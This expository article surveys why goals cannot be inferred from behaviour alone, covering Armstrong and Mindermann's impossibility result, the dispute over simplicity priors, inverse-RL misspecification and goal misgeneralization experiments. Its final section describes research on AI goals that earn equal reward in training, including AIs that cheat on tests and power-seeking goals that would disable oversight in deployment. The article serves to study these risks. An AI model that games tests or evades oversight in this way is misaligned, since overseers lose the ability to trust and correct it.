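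Armstrong (2017), in *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise*, illustrates the difficulty with a classic experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a judgment. Experimenters asked American students whether they would buy a product for the last two digits of their social security number, and then what they would pay for it. The digits strongly affected the answers. In Armstrong's simplified version, a person normally values a keyboard at $25, give or take some noise with a standard deviation of $5. After hearing a number s, the person values it on average at

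¾ · $25 + ¼ · s

Someone whose number is 80 would then offer $38.75, and someone whose number is 20 would offer $23.75. The simplest explanation is a constant value of $25 plus noise, but it becomes less believable as the answers accumulate, because their average approaches $31.25. The remaining explanations are that the keyboard is worth $25 to everyone and the planner contains an anchoring bias, or that the planner is unbiased and people value a keyboard more after hearing a large number. The formula has to go into either the planner or the reward function, and it is about equally long in both. Requiring a simple reward function gives the sensible answer here, but it would go wrong with cooking and music, where, as Armstrong says, people's preferences really are complex.

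A good fit does not necessarily show that the noise model is safe to use. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested how well one can infer rewards by fitting k to simulated people who were short-sighted, too optimistic or too pessimistic. In some cases, all the candidate reward functions explained the biased behavior equally well. This happened both when the noise model described the behavior accurately and when it didn't.

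### Three simple decompositions

Results like Theorem 1 are common in the theory of learning, and a simplicity prior usually gets around them. Most of the billion planners in the count return an arbitrary policy for each reward function and would take a long list to describe, so such a prior would give them very little weight. Armstrong writes that he initially thought description length might solve the problem, but he then found that some of the simplest decompositions are absurd.

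Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate decompositions that work for any policy. One uses a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and another uses the opposite planner, which picks the action with the lowest.

| Planner | Reward function | Conclusion about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the observed policy for any reward function | 0 for everything | Nothing matters to them |
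| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They never make a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Everything they do is a mistake |

A machine that accepted the anti-greedy decomposition would lock the television on weekdays and the gym at weekends.

The economists' counterpart to the greedy decomposition is what Rawat and Rust call the "trivial estimator". Setting λ to 1 and every v(s) to 0 in Cao and colleagues' formula for wavering agents gives this estimator, so the reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability.

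To measure how simple the degenerate decompositions are, Armstrong and Mindermann define six basic operations, each of which should take only a short program:

- attach a reward of zero to a planner
- attach the greedy planner to a reward function
- apply a planner to its reward function, which gives a policy
- put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function
- turn a policy into the planner that always returns it
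- turn a policy into the reward function that gives 1 for following it and 0 otherwise

These operations can be chained to turn any decomposition into the degenerate ones. The first step is to apply the planner to its reward function, which gives the policy. Turning the policy into a planner and pairing it with a reward of zero produces the indifferent decomposition. Turning the policy into a reward function and pairing it with the greedy planner produces the greedy decomposition, and negating both the planner and the reward function then gives the anti-greedy one.

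Let K(p, R) be the description length of a pair, in bits, in a given programming language. The language is c-reasonable if each of these three chains, and also the two minus signs on their own, adds at most c bits to any pair. Writing F for any of the four,

K(F(p, R)) ≤ K(p, R) + c

Proposition 7 states that in a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate decompositions are within c bits of the shortest decomposition of the policy. The proof applies the three chains to the shortest decomposition, whichever it is. Each chain leads to a degenerate decomposition and adds at most c bits.

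Proposition 8 states that a decomposition (p, R) and its negative (−p, −R) are also within c bits of each other. The planner −p reverses the sign of any reward function before planning, so −p(−R) = p(R), and the negative decomposition produces the same policy. Adding the two minus signs lengthens the description by at most c bits. Adding them again restores the original pair and also adds at most c bits, so neither pair's description can be more than c bits longer than the other's. The present-biased person who gets a benefit of 6 from exercise therefore has a negative who dislikes exercise exactly as much and whose description is nearly the same length. The first person's best week is seven days of exercise, while the negative's is seven days of television.

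### How much depends on the language

Pairs "within c bits" of each other can still have very different probabilities. If each additional bit halves the probability, a 10-bit difference makes one pair 1,024 times as probable as the other. A minus sign probably adds a few bits, so a simplicity prior might favor a person's true goal over its negative simply because the true goal needs no minus sign. But which goal needs the minus sign depends on convention. Economists usually describe goals as utilities to maximize, while control engineers describe them as costs to minimize, and a programming language built around costs would put the minus sign in the other pair.

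For ordinary prediction, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes an idealized forecaster that averages over many predictors, giving each a starting weight w. If loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens, the forecaster's total loss never exceeds that of any one predictor by more than −log w, where w is that predictor's weight. If a bad choice of language reduces the best predictor's weight to one in a million, the forecaster loses at most about 20 bits more than that predictor, however long the forecasting continues. But decompositions of the same policy all predict the person's behavior perfectly, so observation never changes their relative probabilities, and the choice of language permanently determines which ones are judged more probable.

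A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft raised a related objection, that the results mean little if the constant C is large. The draft set no upper limit on C and used it for several requirements at once. The published definition of a c-reasonable language is tidier, but it leaves the acceptable size of c to intuition.

### Counting computing time

A short program may take very long to run, and the greedy decomposition looks vulnerable on this point. To find the best action, the greedy planner has to evaluate the reward of every action, and each evaluation runs the person's entire policy. With a thousand actions it does a thousand times the necessary work. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider two measures that include running time:

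Kt = length of planner + length of reward function + log(running time)

KT = length of planner + length of reward function + running time

The indifferent decomposition does well on both, because its planner ignores the reward function and runs the policy once. To make the greedy decomposition do well too, Armstrong and Mindermann let planners read the program that computes the reward function. They then add a short check to the greedy planner: if the reward program has the form "1 for following this policy, 0 otherwise", the planner extracts the policy and runs it directly. The check adds very little length and removes the repetition. But letting planners read the program changes the definition of a planner, which could previously respond only to the rewards themselves, not to how they were programmed. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof.

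They also reject several other remedies. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function would permit the indifferent decomposition, whose reward function is as simple as possible. Limiting only the complexity of the planner would permit the greedy decomposition. Even if the planner and reward function had to be about equally complex, a degenerate decomposition might qualify, for example by using the indifferent planner on weekdays and the greedy planner at weekends.

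The results may not apply to every kind of simplicity. Machine learning systems usually favor simple solutions through regularization, which can be just a penalty on large parameter values. In his introduction to a repost of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Rohin Shah says that the proof is specific to description length and doesn't clearly extend to arbitrary regularization, but he regards it as suggestive evidence that regularization would fail too.

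### The part that remains a conjecture

Proposition 7 establishes that the degenerate decompositions are nearly as simple as possible. The reasonable decomposition, meaning the one that agrees with human judgments about when people are being rational, might be just as simple, or even the simplest of all. Conjecture 9 in the published paper is that its complexity is not close to the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann offer three arguments for the conjecture but don't attempt a formal proof, because a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably already solve most of the problem of inferring goals.

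One is that a reasonable decomposition contains an enormous amount of information. It has to specify, for every situation, how far the person's action falls short of the best one. The draft defines this shortfall for each state s as

B(s) = R(s, the person's action) − (the highest R(s, a) for any action a)

B is 0 everywhere for the indifferent and greedy decompositions, and −1 everywhere for the anti-greedy one. For the present-biased person with a benefit of 6, B is −1 on weekdays and 0 at weekends if we count each benefit together with the exercise that produced it. A real person's B would have to describe every bias, lapse of memory and failure to plan ahead. People recognize such mistakes in each other easily, so they tend to underestimate how much a full description would contain.

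But a real person's policy also contains an enormous amount of information, and B might follow from it by some short rule. The conjecture therefore depends on a second argument, that a reasonable decomposition involves many choices the policy leaves open. For example, it must treat anchoring as a mistake but paying more for better chocolate as a preference, even though both are patterns of paying more in some circumstances than in others. People also disagree about where to draw such lines, which would be surprising if a simple rule could draw them from the behavior.

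The draft turned this argument into a conditional theorem. It assumed that describing the policy and B together takes at least 5C bits more than describing the policy alone, with the inequality strict. The reasonable decomposition and at most C additional bits are enough to compute both the policy and B, so the decomposition must be more than 4C bits longer than the policy. The degenerate decompositions are simpler because they are at most 4C bits longer than the policy. The reviewer who had complained about the size of C called the assumption strong and unjustified, and suspected that the authors had picked the number 5 to make the proof work. That reviewer raised the paper's score after the authors explained why B should be complex. A different reviewer objected that the paper made strong claims about human behavior without any experiments on people.

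The remaining argument is that many people have tried to separate what others want from the mistakes they make, and nobody has found a simple way to derive a reasonable decomposition from behavior. This is weak evidence, because short programs can be very hard to find. Daniel Kokotajlo challenged the conjecture in 2019.

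## The dispute since 2019 over simplicity and the assumptions that break the tie

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts of AI progress, objected that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning proves too much, because it would also defeat Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by laws L and initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. Here too one can build degenerate pairs:

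| | A person's policy π | The history of the universe E |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable pair | Real biases, real goals | Real laws, real initial conditions |
| All the content in the first part | A planner that always returns π, a reward of zero | Laws that list every event in E, no initial conditions |
| All the content in the second part | A greedy planner, a reward for following π | Laws that do nothing, initial conditions that contain all of E |

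Each degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the shortest description of E. The arguments for Conjecture 9 also carry over, because the real laws and initial conditions are complicated, they settle questions that the history leaves open, and physicists haven't finished finding them after centuries of work. Yet few philosophers of science would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

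A wrong pair of laws and conditions can do harm in physics too. Kokotajlo asks whether anyone would have launched nuclear weapons if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. We answer by changing the conditions and applying the same laws. But if the laws are just a list of everything that happened, they predict no launch whatever the conditions are, so publishing the codes appears safe.

### Whether the reasonable decomposition could be the shortest

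Kokotajlo proposed the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis as an alternative to Conjecture 9. Under this hypothesis, the reasonable decomposition is also the shortest way to generate the person's policy. This is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved. The indifferent decomposition contains a program for the policy. If the shortest such program applies the person's real planner to their real goal, the indifferent decomposition consists of the reasonable one plus a wrapper. If the wrapper is 20 bits long, a prior that halves the probability for each additional bit would make the reasonable decomposition about a million times as probable as the indifferent one.

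However, Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate decompositions are within c bits of the shortest, so the reasonable one can be at most c bits shorter than any of them. If c is 3, it is at most eight times as probable as any of them. It could also be longer than they are by any number of bits.

Kokotajlo grants that a reasonable decomposition is complicated and contains more information than the policy, but denies that this makes it longer than the alternatives. For example, the phrase "twenty nines" is shorter than the number it describes, even though it also contains the spelling of "nine".

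Armstrong replied with a comparison to compressed files. One file unzips into a picture and a blank image. Another unzips into the same picture and a second, intricate image. Unless the intricate image follows from the picture, the second file must be larger. The picture is the policy, and the second image is the bias function B, which records how far each act falls short of the best one. In symbols, and ignoring small corrections,

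K(p, R) ≥ K(π) + K(B | π)

for a reasonable decomposition (p, R), where K(B | π) is the length of the shortest program that computes B from the policy. The degenerate decompositions need only about K(π), because their bias functions are constant.

Kokotajlo answered that this begs the question, because K(B | π) is small if his hypothesis is true. Armstrong conceded that there might be a short way to derive the biases from the policy, but took the failure to find one as evidence against it. He said that such a derivation would require listing all the programs that generate the policy and are no longer than the shortest one that generates both the policy and the biases. If there are a thousand, 10 more bits are enough to pick out the right one. The size of the gap therefore depends on the number of these programs, which nobody knows.

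One participant in the debate thought there must be many rival decompositions, so the correct one would almost never be the simplest. Kokotajlo replied that adding a pointless twist to a theory makes it slightly longer, so Occam's razor still favors the original. His reply rules out rivals made by adding something to the correct decomposition, but not a rival that moves the anchoring formula from the planner to the reward function, since the formula is about equally long in either place.

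Simplicity does seem to help in some cases. Kokotajlo describes a person who claims to care about the poor but gives little, and gives it conspicuously and ineffectively. A desire to look caring would explain all three facts, whereas real concern would require a separate excuse for each. Many people would accept the first explanation because it is simpler.

Even so, Kokotajlo suspected that his own hypothesis was false. A short program might describe the person's policy in a useless way, by simulating a simple universe whose inhabitants happen to write it out. He hoped that counting computing time might exclude such cases. He also expected the shortest account of a human mind to have many components that don't divide neatly into a planner and a goal. People would then have to debate which components a machine should serve and which it should improve on.

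### Where the analogy with physics breaks down

Armstrong's main reply to the analogy was that physicists want to predict what happens, including what would happen under other conditions, and could complete that task with unlimited data and computing power. Someone who knew just as much about a person would have the person's complete policy but would still have to decide which acts were mistakes. Kokotajlo thought physicists would still need laws to answer questions like the one about the launch codes. But a policy already covers situations that never arise, and an equally complete account of the universe would too. Another participant pointed out that an idealized forecaster can answer such questions without separating laws from conditions, by adding the imagined event to the record and predicting what comes next.

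A comment that drew little attention identifies a more basic difference between physics and inferring goals. The history of the universe contains an enormous number of cases in which the same laws turn one state into the next, so observations soon contradict a wrong law. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, but a person supplies only one policy, for one reward function that nobody sees. In the small television example, the planner assigns a policy to each of 16 possible reward functions, and the observer learns one of those policies without knowing which reward function it belongs to. The success of Occam's razor in physics is therefore weak evidence that it would work for goals.

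The two men also disagreed about what follows from Proposition 8, which states that a decomposition and its negative are about equally simple. Kokotajlo objected that any theory has a doubly negated version, so the same reasoning would undermine Occam's razor everywhere. In physics, however, the choice between the two versions is harmless. Physicists could call the electron's charge positive and reverse all other charges and fields to match, and every prediction would stay the same. The choice matters for goals, because a machine that confuses a person's goal with its negative would act against that person, for example by locking the gym when it should lock the television.

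The near-tie is proved, and nobody in the dispute found an error in the proof. Whether the reasonable decomposition wins or loses the tie is still conjecture.

### What people say about their own mistakes

Another proposal was that a decomposition must also fit what people say about themselves, for example that they would be exercising instead of watching television if they were more rational. This seems to exclude decompositions in which nobody ever errs.

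Armstrong answered that speech is also behavior, so the policy already includes it. The greedy decomposition explains the remark about exercise by positing a reward for making it. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) compares such statements to a dishonest politician's speech, which shows what the politician says but is poor evidence of what is true. He also quotes Herodotus, who wrote that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. Sensible readers consider who Herodotus was and how people exaggerate, rather than treating the line as a measurement of human preferences. To do this, they rely on the understanding of people that the machine lacks.

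Sammy Martin, commenting on the essay, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. People discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences, so a difference between the two may expose a bias. This could reduce the number of assumptions a machine needs, but it still requires assuming that the same preferences lie behind both.

### Goals as a way of describing an agent

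Armstrong's replies rest on the view that a decomposition isn't a fact about the agent. He likens it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer treats a system as having beliefs and desires because that makes it easier to predict. Armstrong instead adopts the stance to work out what would satisfy the person.

A reader of Armstrong's essay *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* supported this view with the example of a chess program. One version looks for the move with the highest score, and another reverses the sign of every score and looks for the lowest. If the second version runs on a computer that stores positive and negative numbers the other way round, the same wires carry the same signals as in the first version, so nothing in the hardware makes one program rational and the other perverse.

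The same reader nevertheless doubted that goals are only descriptions. Misery seems bad in itself, whatever sign an observer gives it. Two descriptions of equal length can also correspond to physical systems of unequal complexity. Descending a mountain on a map is as easy as climbing its inverse, but a ball rolls down the real mountain without any machinery. Armstrong maintained that preferences exist only in the description. If he is right, calling a decomposition "true" can only mean that people would endorse it, and there is no reason to expect a simplicity prior to select a decomposition they would endorse.

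### Charging for complicated goals

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a definition under which some behavior is goal-directed and some isn't. It requires that the goal be much cheaper to describe than the behavior it explains. For a policy π, a goal U and a set of beliefs about the world, let

g = C(cheapest policy that does at least as well as π) − C(U) − D

where "well" means by the standard of U and the beliefs. C is a cost in bits and D is a charge for peculiar beliefs. The policy's goal-directed intelligence is the highest g that any combination of goal and beliefs achieves. If the goal costs 1,000 bits, the beliefs 500 and the cheapest equally good policy 5,000, then g is 3,500.

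C is a weighted sum of the length of a program, the logarithms of the times needed to prepare and to run it, and the memory that each of these steps needs. Computing costs matter because "the best policy for this goal" is itself a short description of a policy, though carrying it out may take a vast amount of calculation. In chess, for example, the rules and the aim are brief and playing well is expensive. (Kosoy later found that a version without computing costs also makes sense, because it relies on an ideal prior that no computer can calculate.)

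The definition excludes all three degenerate decompositions. In the greedy one, the goal is to follow π, which is about as complex as π itself, so g is close to zero. In the indifferent one, every policy does equally well, including a trivial policy that always takes the same action, so g is again close to zero. In the anti-greedy one, π is the worst possible policy, so the trivial policy does at least as well.

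The definition excludes the sign flip for the same reason, since someone who pursues U skillfully does badly by the standard of −U. But this depends on the words "at least as well". If the definition said "at least as badly" instead, −U would get exactly the score that U had before. The choice of sign therefore comes from assuming that agents pursue their goals, which is sensible but doesn't follow from behavior.

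Some policies are too simple for the definition to reveal any goal. Since π does at least as well as itself, g can't exceed the complexity of π, which is close to zero for a policy of watching television on weekdays and exercising at weekends. For more complicated policies, two quite different goals might both score highly. Kosoy conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent policy has essentially one goal, meaning that acting optimally on any other high-scoring goal would lose very little. She presented this as an alternative to Armstrong's conclusion, but then wrote that her formal statement was probably false and that a different version might hold.

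Orseau and colleagues had taken a similar approach in 2018. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), they used a simplicity prior over goals to judge whether a system is an agent or "just a device". They fixed the planner in advance by assuming that an agent takes the best action except for occasional random ones.

### Assumptions that observation can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge each other's goals, so they must share many of these assumptions, but they don't share all of them. In a 1974 experiment, Slovic and Tversky asked people which answer to a well-known puzzle about risky choices was rational. The participants disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

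Economists usually assume full rationality, which can be a very productive assumption. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had long been high and had barely changed, so past behavior gave little evidence of how people would respond to a tax cut. Gillingham and colleagues assumed that buyers were rational, estimated people's preferences, and calculated that lower taxes on new cars and higher taxes on fuel would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. The conclusion that most citizens would benefit depends most directly on the assumption of rationality, because if buyers neglect future fuel costs, their choices are a poor guide to what benefits them.

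Programmers often make normative assumptions without noticing. Armstrong's example in *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* is a company that wants to remove clickbait from its feeds. Its programmers collect examples, train a neural network, correct its errors and repeat. They could use the same method to find photos of dogs, but whether a photo shows a dog is a fairly objective question. Clickbait is roughly what people click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see, so every label contains a judgment about what people want. Even a step that feels like fixing a bug can add such a judgment. Armstrong expects trouble when the system meets new kinds of posts, and when the users' assumptions differ from the programmers'.

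It is still unclear how many assumptions a machine would need. Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which people label a few examples, such as one case of anchoring as a bias, and the machine generalizes correctly. It could then understand psychology papers and novels and learn the rest from them. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for this to work. Anchoring resembles a taste more than it resembles hindsight bias, so a few labels wouldn't show where preferences end and biases begin. Even a more intelligent machine would keep making large errors in cases the labels didn't cover.

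### Inferring biases and goals together

Evans and colleagues tested an approach in which researchers supply a short list of possible biases. Their simulated agents walk through a small town to find somewhere to eat. An agent may have false beliefs about which places are open, may choose partly at random, and may give a reward d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + h·d), where h is the strength of the bias toward nearer rewards. Some agents foresee that this bias will affect their later choices, and others don't. The program calculates how probable each combination of traits and preferences is, given the agent's route.

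In one test, the agent ate at a donut shop twice and once took a detour that avoided the donuts and ate at a vegetarian cafe. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. A version without the bias inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 percent thought the agent preferred the cafe, but the margin of error was 7 points, so an even split is also possible.

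Other participants explained single trips in their own words. Without information about what the agent knew or liked, their explanations and the program's inferences both favored false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. Similarly, an AI model's confusion can look like bad intent. These experiments show that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that either are right, because human judgment was the standard of comparison.

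Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn a person's biases instead of listing them in advance. They trained a neural network to act as the planner and assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. That assumption alone doesn't rule out the sign flip, so they also assumed either that the observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. To apply the second of these, they trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

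They tested this on twelve kinds of simulated agents, including short-sighted, overconfident and noisy ones, in mazes of 14 by 14 squares. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. For the method with known rewards, 7,000 of these came with the rewards attached. The researchers then planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the achievable true reward this earned:

| Method | Average share of achievable reward |
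|---|---|
| Assume an optimal agent | 67.0% |
| Assume a noisily rational agent | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Theorem 1 in a real learning system. When the method did not begin with an optimal planner, the rewards it inferred were almost worthless, but it predicted behavior in new mazes better than any other method. Someone who judged the methods by their predictions would therefore have picked the one that inferred rewards worst. For optimal agents, it predicted 72 percent of actions, compared with 64 percent when it began with an optimal planner.

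However, Shah and colleagues concluded that they gained less by learning the biases than they lost by planning approximately. For optimal agents, an exact planning algorithm in place of the neural network earned 98.1 percent, while the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9 percent. The exact algorithm also did well with most of the biased agents, but it earned only 8.7 percent when an otherwise optimal agent was noisy. Better networks could reduce the loss from approximate planning. A harder problem is that people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would violate the assumption that both methods share.

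### How small errors about the planner spread

Every practical model of human planning is somewhat wrong, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raised the question of how much of that error has to be removed. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measured the error this causes in the inferred reward on a scale from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order.

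Assuming the wrong level of noise causes no error on this scale, because it multiplies all preferences by the same factor. But Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor γ is wrong by any amount, the resulting error is 0.5 or more for some reward functions. This holds for both rational and noisily rational planners.

The earlier example of the door from A to B shows why. Suppose the observer believes that γ is 0.89 and sees a rational agent go through. The agent's reward function may give it 1 point for going through and nothing afterwards, or 90 points for going through and a loss of 11 at each later step in B. With γ at 0.89, the later losses add up to 89, so the trip is worth 1 point under either reward function. If γ is really 0.9, the losses add up to 99 and the trip is worth −9 under the second. An assistant that inferred the second reward function and then planned with the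 correct γ would keep the agent out of a room it wanted to enter. Larger rewards and losses would produce the same reversal with an even smaller error in γ.

Heidhues and Strack show that economists can get widely varying estimates of people's time preferences from the same data, depending on which common assumptions they make about the form of people's payoffs. They also question a popular piece of evidence for self-control problems, which is that some students set themselves early deadlines. In their model, a present-biased person whose circumstances don't change over time would never pay for an earlier deadline, so these students must either expect their circumstances to change or have preferences of another kind.

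Small errors in the observed policy can be just as misleading. A noisily rational person with k = 1 who prefers television to exercise by 0.01 points chooses television 50.25 percent of the time, and one who prefers exercise by the same amount chooses television 49.75 percent of the time. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to confuse a goal with its opposite. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for any planner whose behavior changes smoothly with the rewards. The confusion does little harm here because both people are nearly indifferent. It would do more harm if they cared a lot but chose very erratically, and their choices can't show which is the case.

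These are worst cases. An observer who knew that being in B is worth nothing could rule out the second reward function. Skalse and Abate mention that their results can be avoided by restricting the possible reward functions, provided the true one stays in the set. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of bias led to large errors, but better models led to smaller ones.

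### Testing for a bias by intervening

Observers can intervene as well as refine their models of a person. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities, much like slot machines. The user wants successes but may misperceive the results, and the observer sees only the choices.

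Suppose an option succeeds 80 percent of the time, and the user overlooks a quarter of the successes. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 60 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no record of choices, however long, changes the odds between the two explanations.

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. The more a user trusts an option, the more likely they are to mistake its failures for successes, and they may stay with a bad option forever. The observer can test for this by making the option fail many times in a row. For example, a user might start out expecting it to succeed 99 percent of the time, based on the equivalent of 100 trials. After 200 forced failures, an unbiased user would expect success only 33 percent of the time and would probably switch, while a user who mistook every failure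 for a success would expect it 99.7 percent of the time and stay. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the user starts out confident enough, a finite run of failures can separate the two types with as little error as the observer likes. They leave open whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias.

The test can fail for the user who overlooks a fixed share of successes, because that user registers the forced failures as accurately as anyone else. It also assumes that what the user wants is known, which rules out the possibility that a user who stays with an option through 200 failures simply likes it.

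## Trained models: one training record, many goals, from 2021

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows everything a person would do and still can't tell what the person wants. The developer of an AI model has different evidence. In reinforcement learning, the developer writes a reward function, and a training program adjusts the model until its actions earn a lot of reward. The developer knows this function exactly and can record everything the model does in training. But the record covers a finite number of situations, and models with quite different goals could have behaved the same way in all of them.

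This leaves two gaps between the evidence and the goal. First, the training record fits many policies, which differ in situations that never came up in training. Second, by the 2017 theorem, each of those policies fits every goal. A developer can narrow the first gap by running the finished model in new situations and seeing what it does, but more observation can't close the second.

### A coin at the end of the level

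In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated the first gap with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and receives 10 points of reward for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, the agent got there competently. The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

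Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal. A reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end agree on every training level, so the training record can't distinguish them. They connect this to Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability, except that here the training program, as well as the observer, lacks the environments that would distinguish the goals. The goal the agent acquires therefore depends on what its network learns most easily.

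A later experiment measured how little the coin affected the agent's behavior. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 percent. They think the small difference comes from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

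The agent may have learned to head for the wall rather than to run right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. The agent's network also contains a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So the part of the network that chose actions and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

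Sometimes it isn't clear what the right goal would be. In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the developer cared about shape or color, and the training rewards would have been the same either way.

A little variety in training can help a lot. When 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent found coins anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could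 appear in quite a large area. A substitute goal can evidently survive training even when it doesn't match the reward perfectly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and more than 250 new environments, and they emphasize the role of salient features in how agents generalize.

To distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that is merely failing, Langosco and colleagues needed a definition of pursuing a goal. They adapted the test by Orseau and colleagues, which compares two explanations of an observed path τ:

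p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · prior(R), summed over goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · prior(d), summed over fixed rules d

An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward but the agent explanation of its behavior is more probable than the device explanation. In a grid of 400 squares, Langosco and colleagues simulated an agent that kept going to the square where its target used to be. The negative logarithms of the probabilities were 14.1 for the agent explanation and 30 for the device explanation, which makes the agent explanation about 8 million times as probable. For a random path, they were 72 and 69, which slightly favors the device explanation. The test avoids the 2017 theorem by fixing the planner in advance, and in this grid it also assumes that the agent's goal is to reach a single square. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose a useful prior over goals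 for a complex environment.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to keep both candidate goals open instead. Their program used the new levels, without receiving any rewards there, to construct two reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. An agent that maximized the average of the two got the coin in 65.42 percent of the levels. The researchers could also show a person a picture of success under each function and ask which was correct. Because the program had already reduced the possible goals to two, the answer needed to supply only one bit of information, and with it the agent got the coin 71.70 percent of the time. The person's answer is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong had argued machines need.

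### Goals that earn the same reward

The rival goals in the coin game are easy to guess after looking at a few levels, but they are much harder to guess for a language model that trains on many kinds of tasks. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a general method called the behavioral selection model. It treats an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning computations that influence its actions. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to well-rewarded actions. To predict whether a pattern will spread, one works out which actions it favors and then whether the consequences of those actions would strengthen the pattern.

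Consider an AI that learns to write code. Its reward is the number of tests the code passes plus a score from another model that rates the answer. The consequences form a chain:

tests passed and a high rating → reward → influence on the deployed AI → long-term power

Patterns that aim at quite different links of this chain can do equally well in training.

| Goal | Why it can earn the most reward in training | Possible behavior in deployment |
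|---|---|---|
| Reward, or something close to it | Training selects for reward directly | Keeps following whatever incentives are at hand |
| Long-term power | The AI must do well in training to have influence later | Disables oversight or takes control when it can |
| A patchwork of proxies, such as passing tests and pleasing the rater | With the right weights, the proxies add up to the reward | Depends on the patchwork, and may resemble training |

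Mallen clarified in 2026 that all of these goals lead to the same behavior in training if only one way of behaving earns the most reward. All of them would make the AI cheat on a test whenever cheating earned more reward, so an observer who catches an AI cheating learns little about why it cheats. An AI that wants reward may find new and more dangerous ways to get it as its abilities grow, while one that has only picked up a habit of cheating on tests probably won't.

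An AI with the developer's intended goal may score lower in training than an AI with a different goal. If 2 of 100 tests contain mistakes, an AI whose only goal is to write correct code passes 98, while an AI with any of the goals in the table finds a way to pass all 100. Training could still produce the intended goal, because it stops long before behavior is optimal. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without cheating in some of the ways that would have been rewarded, because the models never tried them.

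When training rewards several goals equally, the outcome depends on which of them a network tends to learn. Mallen and Shlegeris list several considerations, which favor different goals. For example, there are far more possible long-term goals than goals close to reward, and almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. But training may favor an AI that pursues reward directly, because it doesn't spend time reasoning about how reward will serve a later purpose. A reader objected that counting goals proves nothing without knowing how likely a network is to learn each one. The same difficulty arose with simplicity, where the programming language used to write explanations affects which one ranks as simplest.

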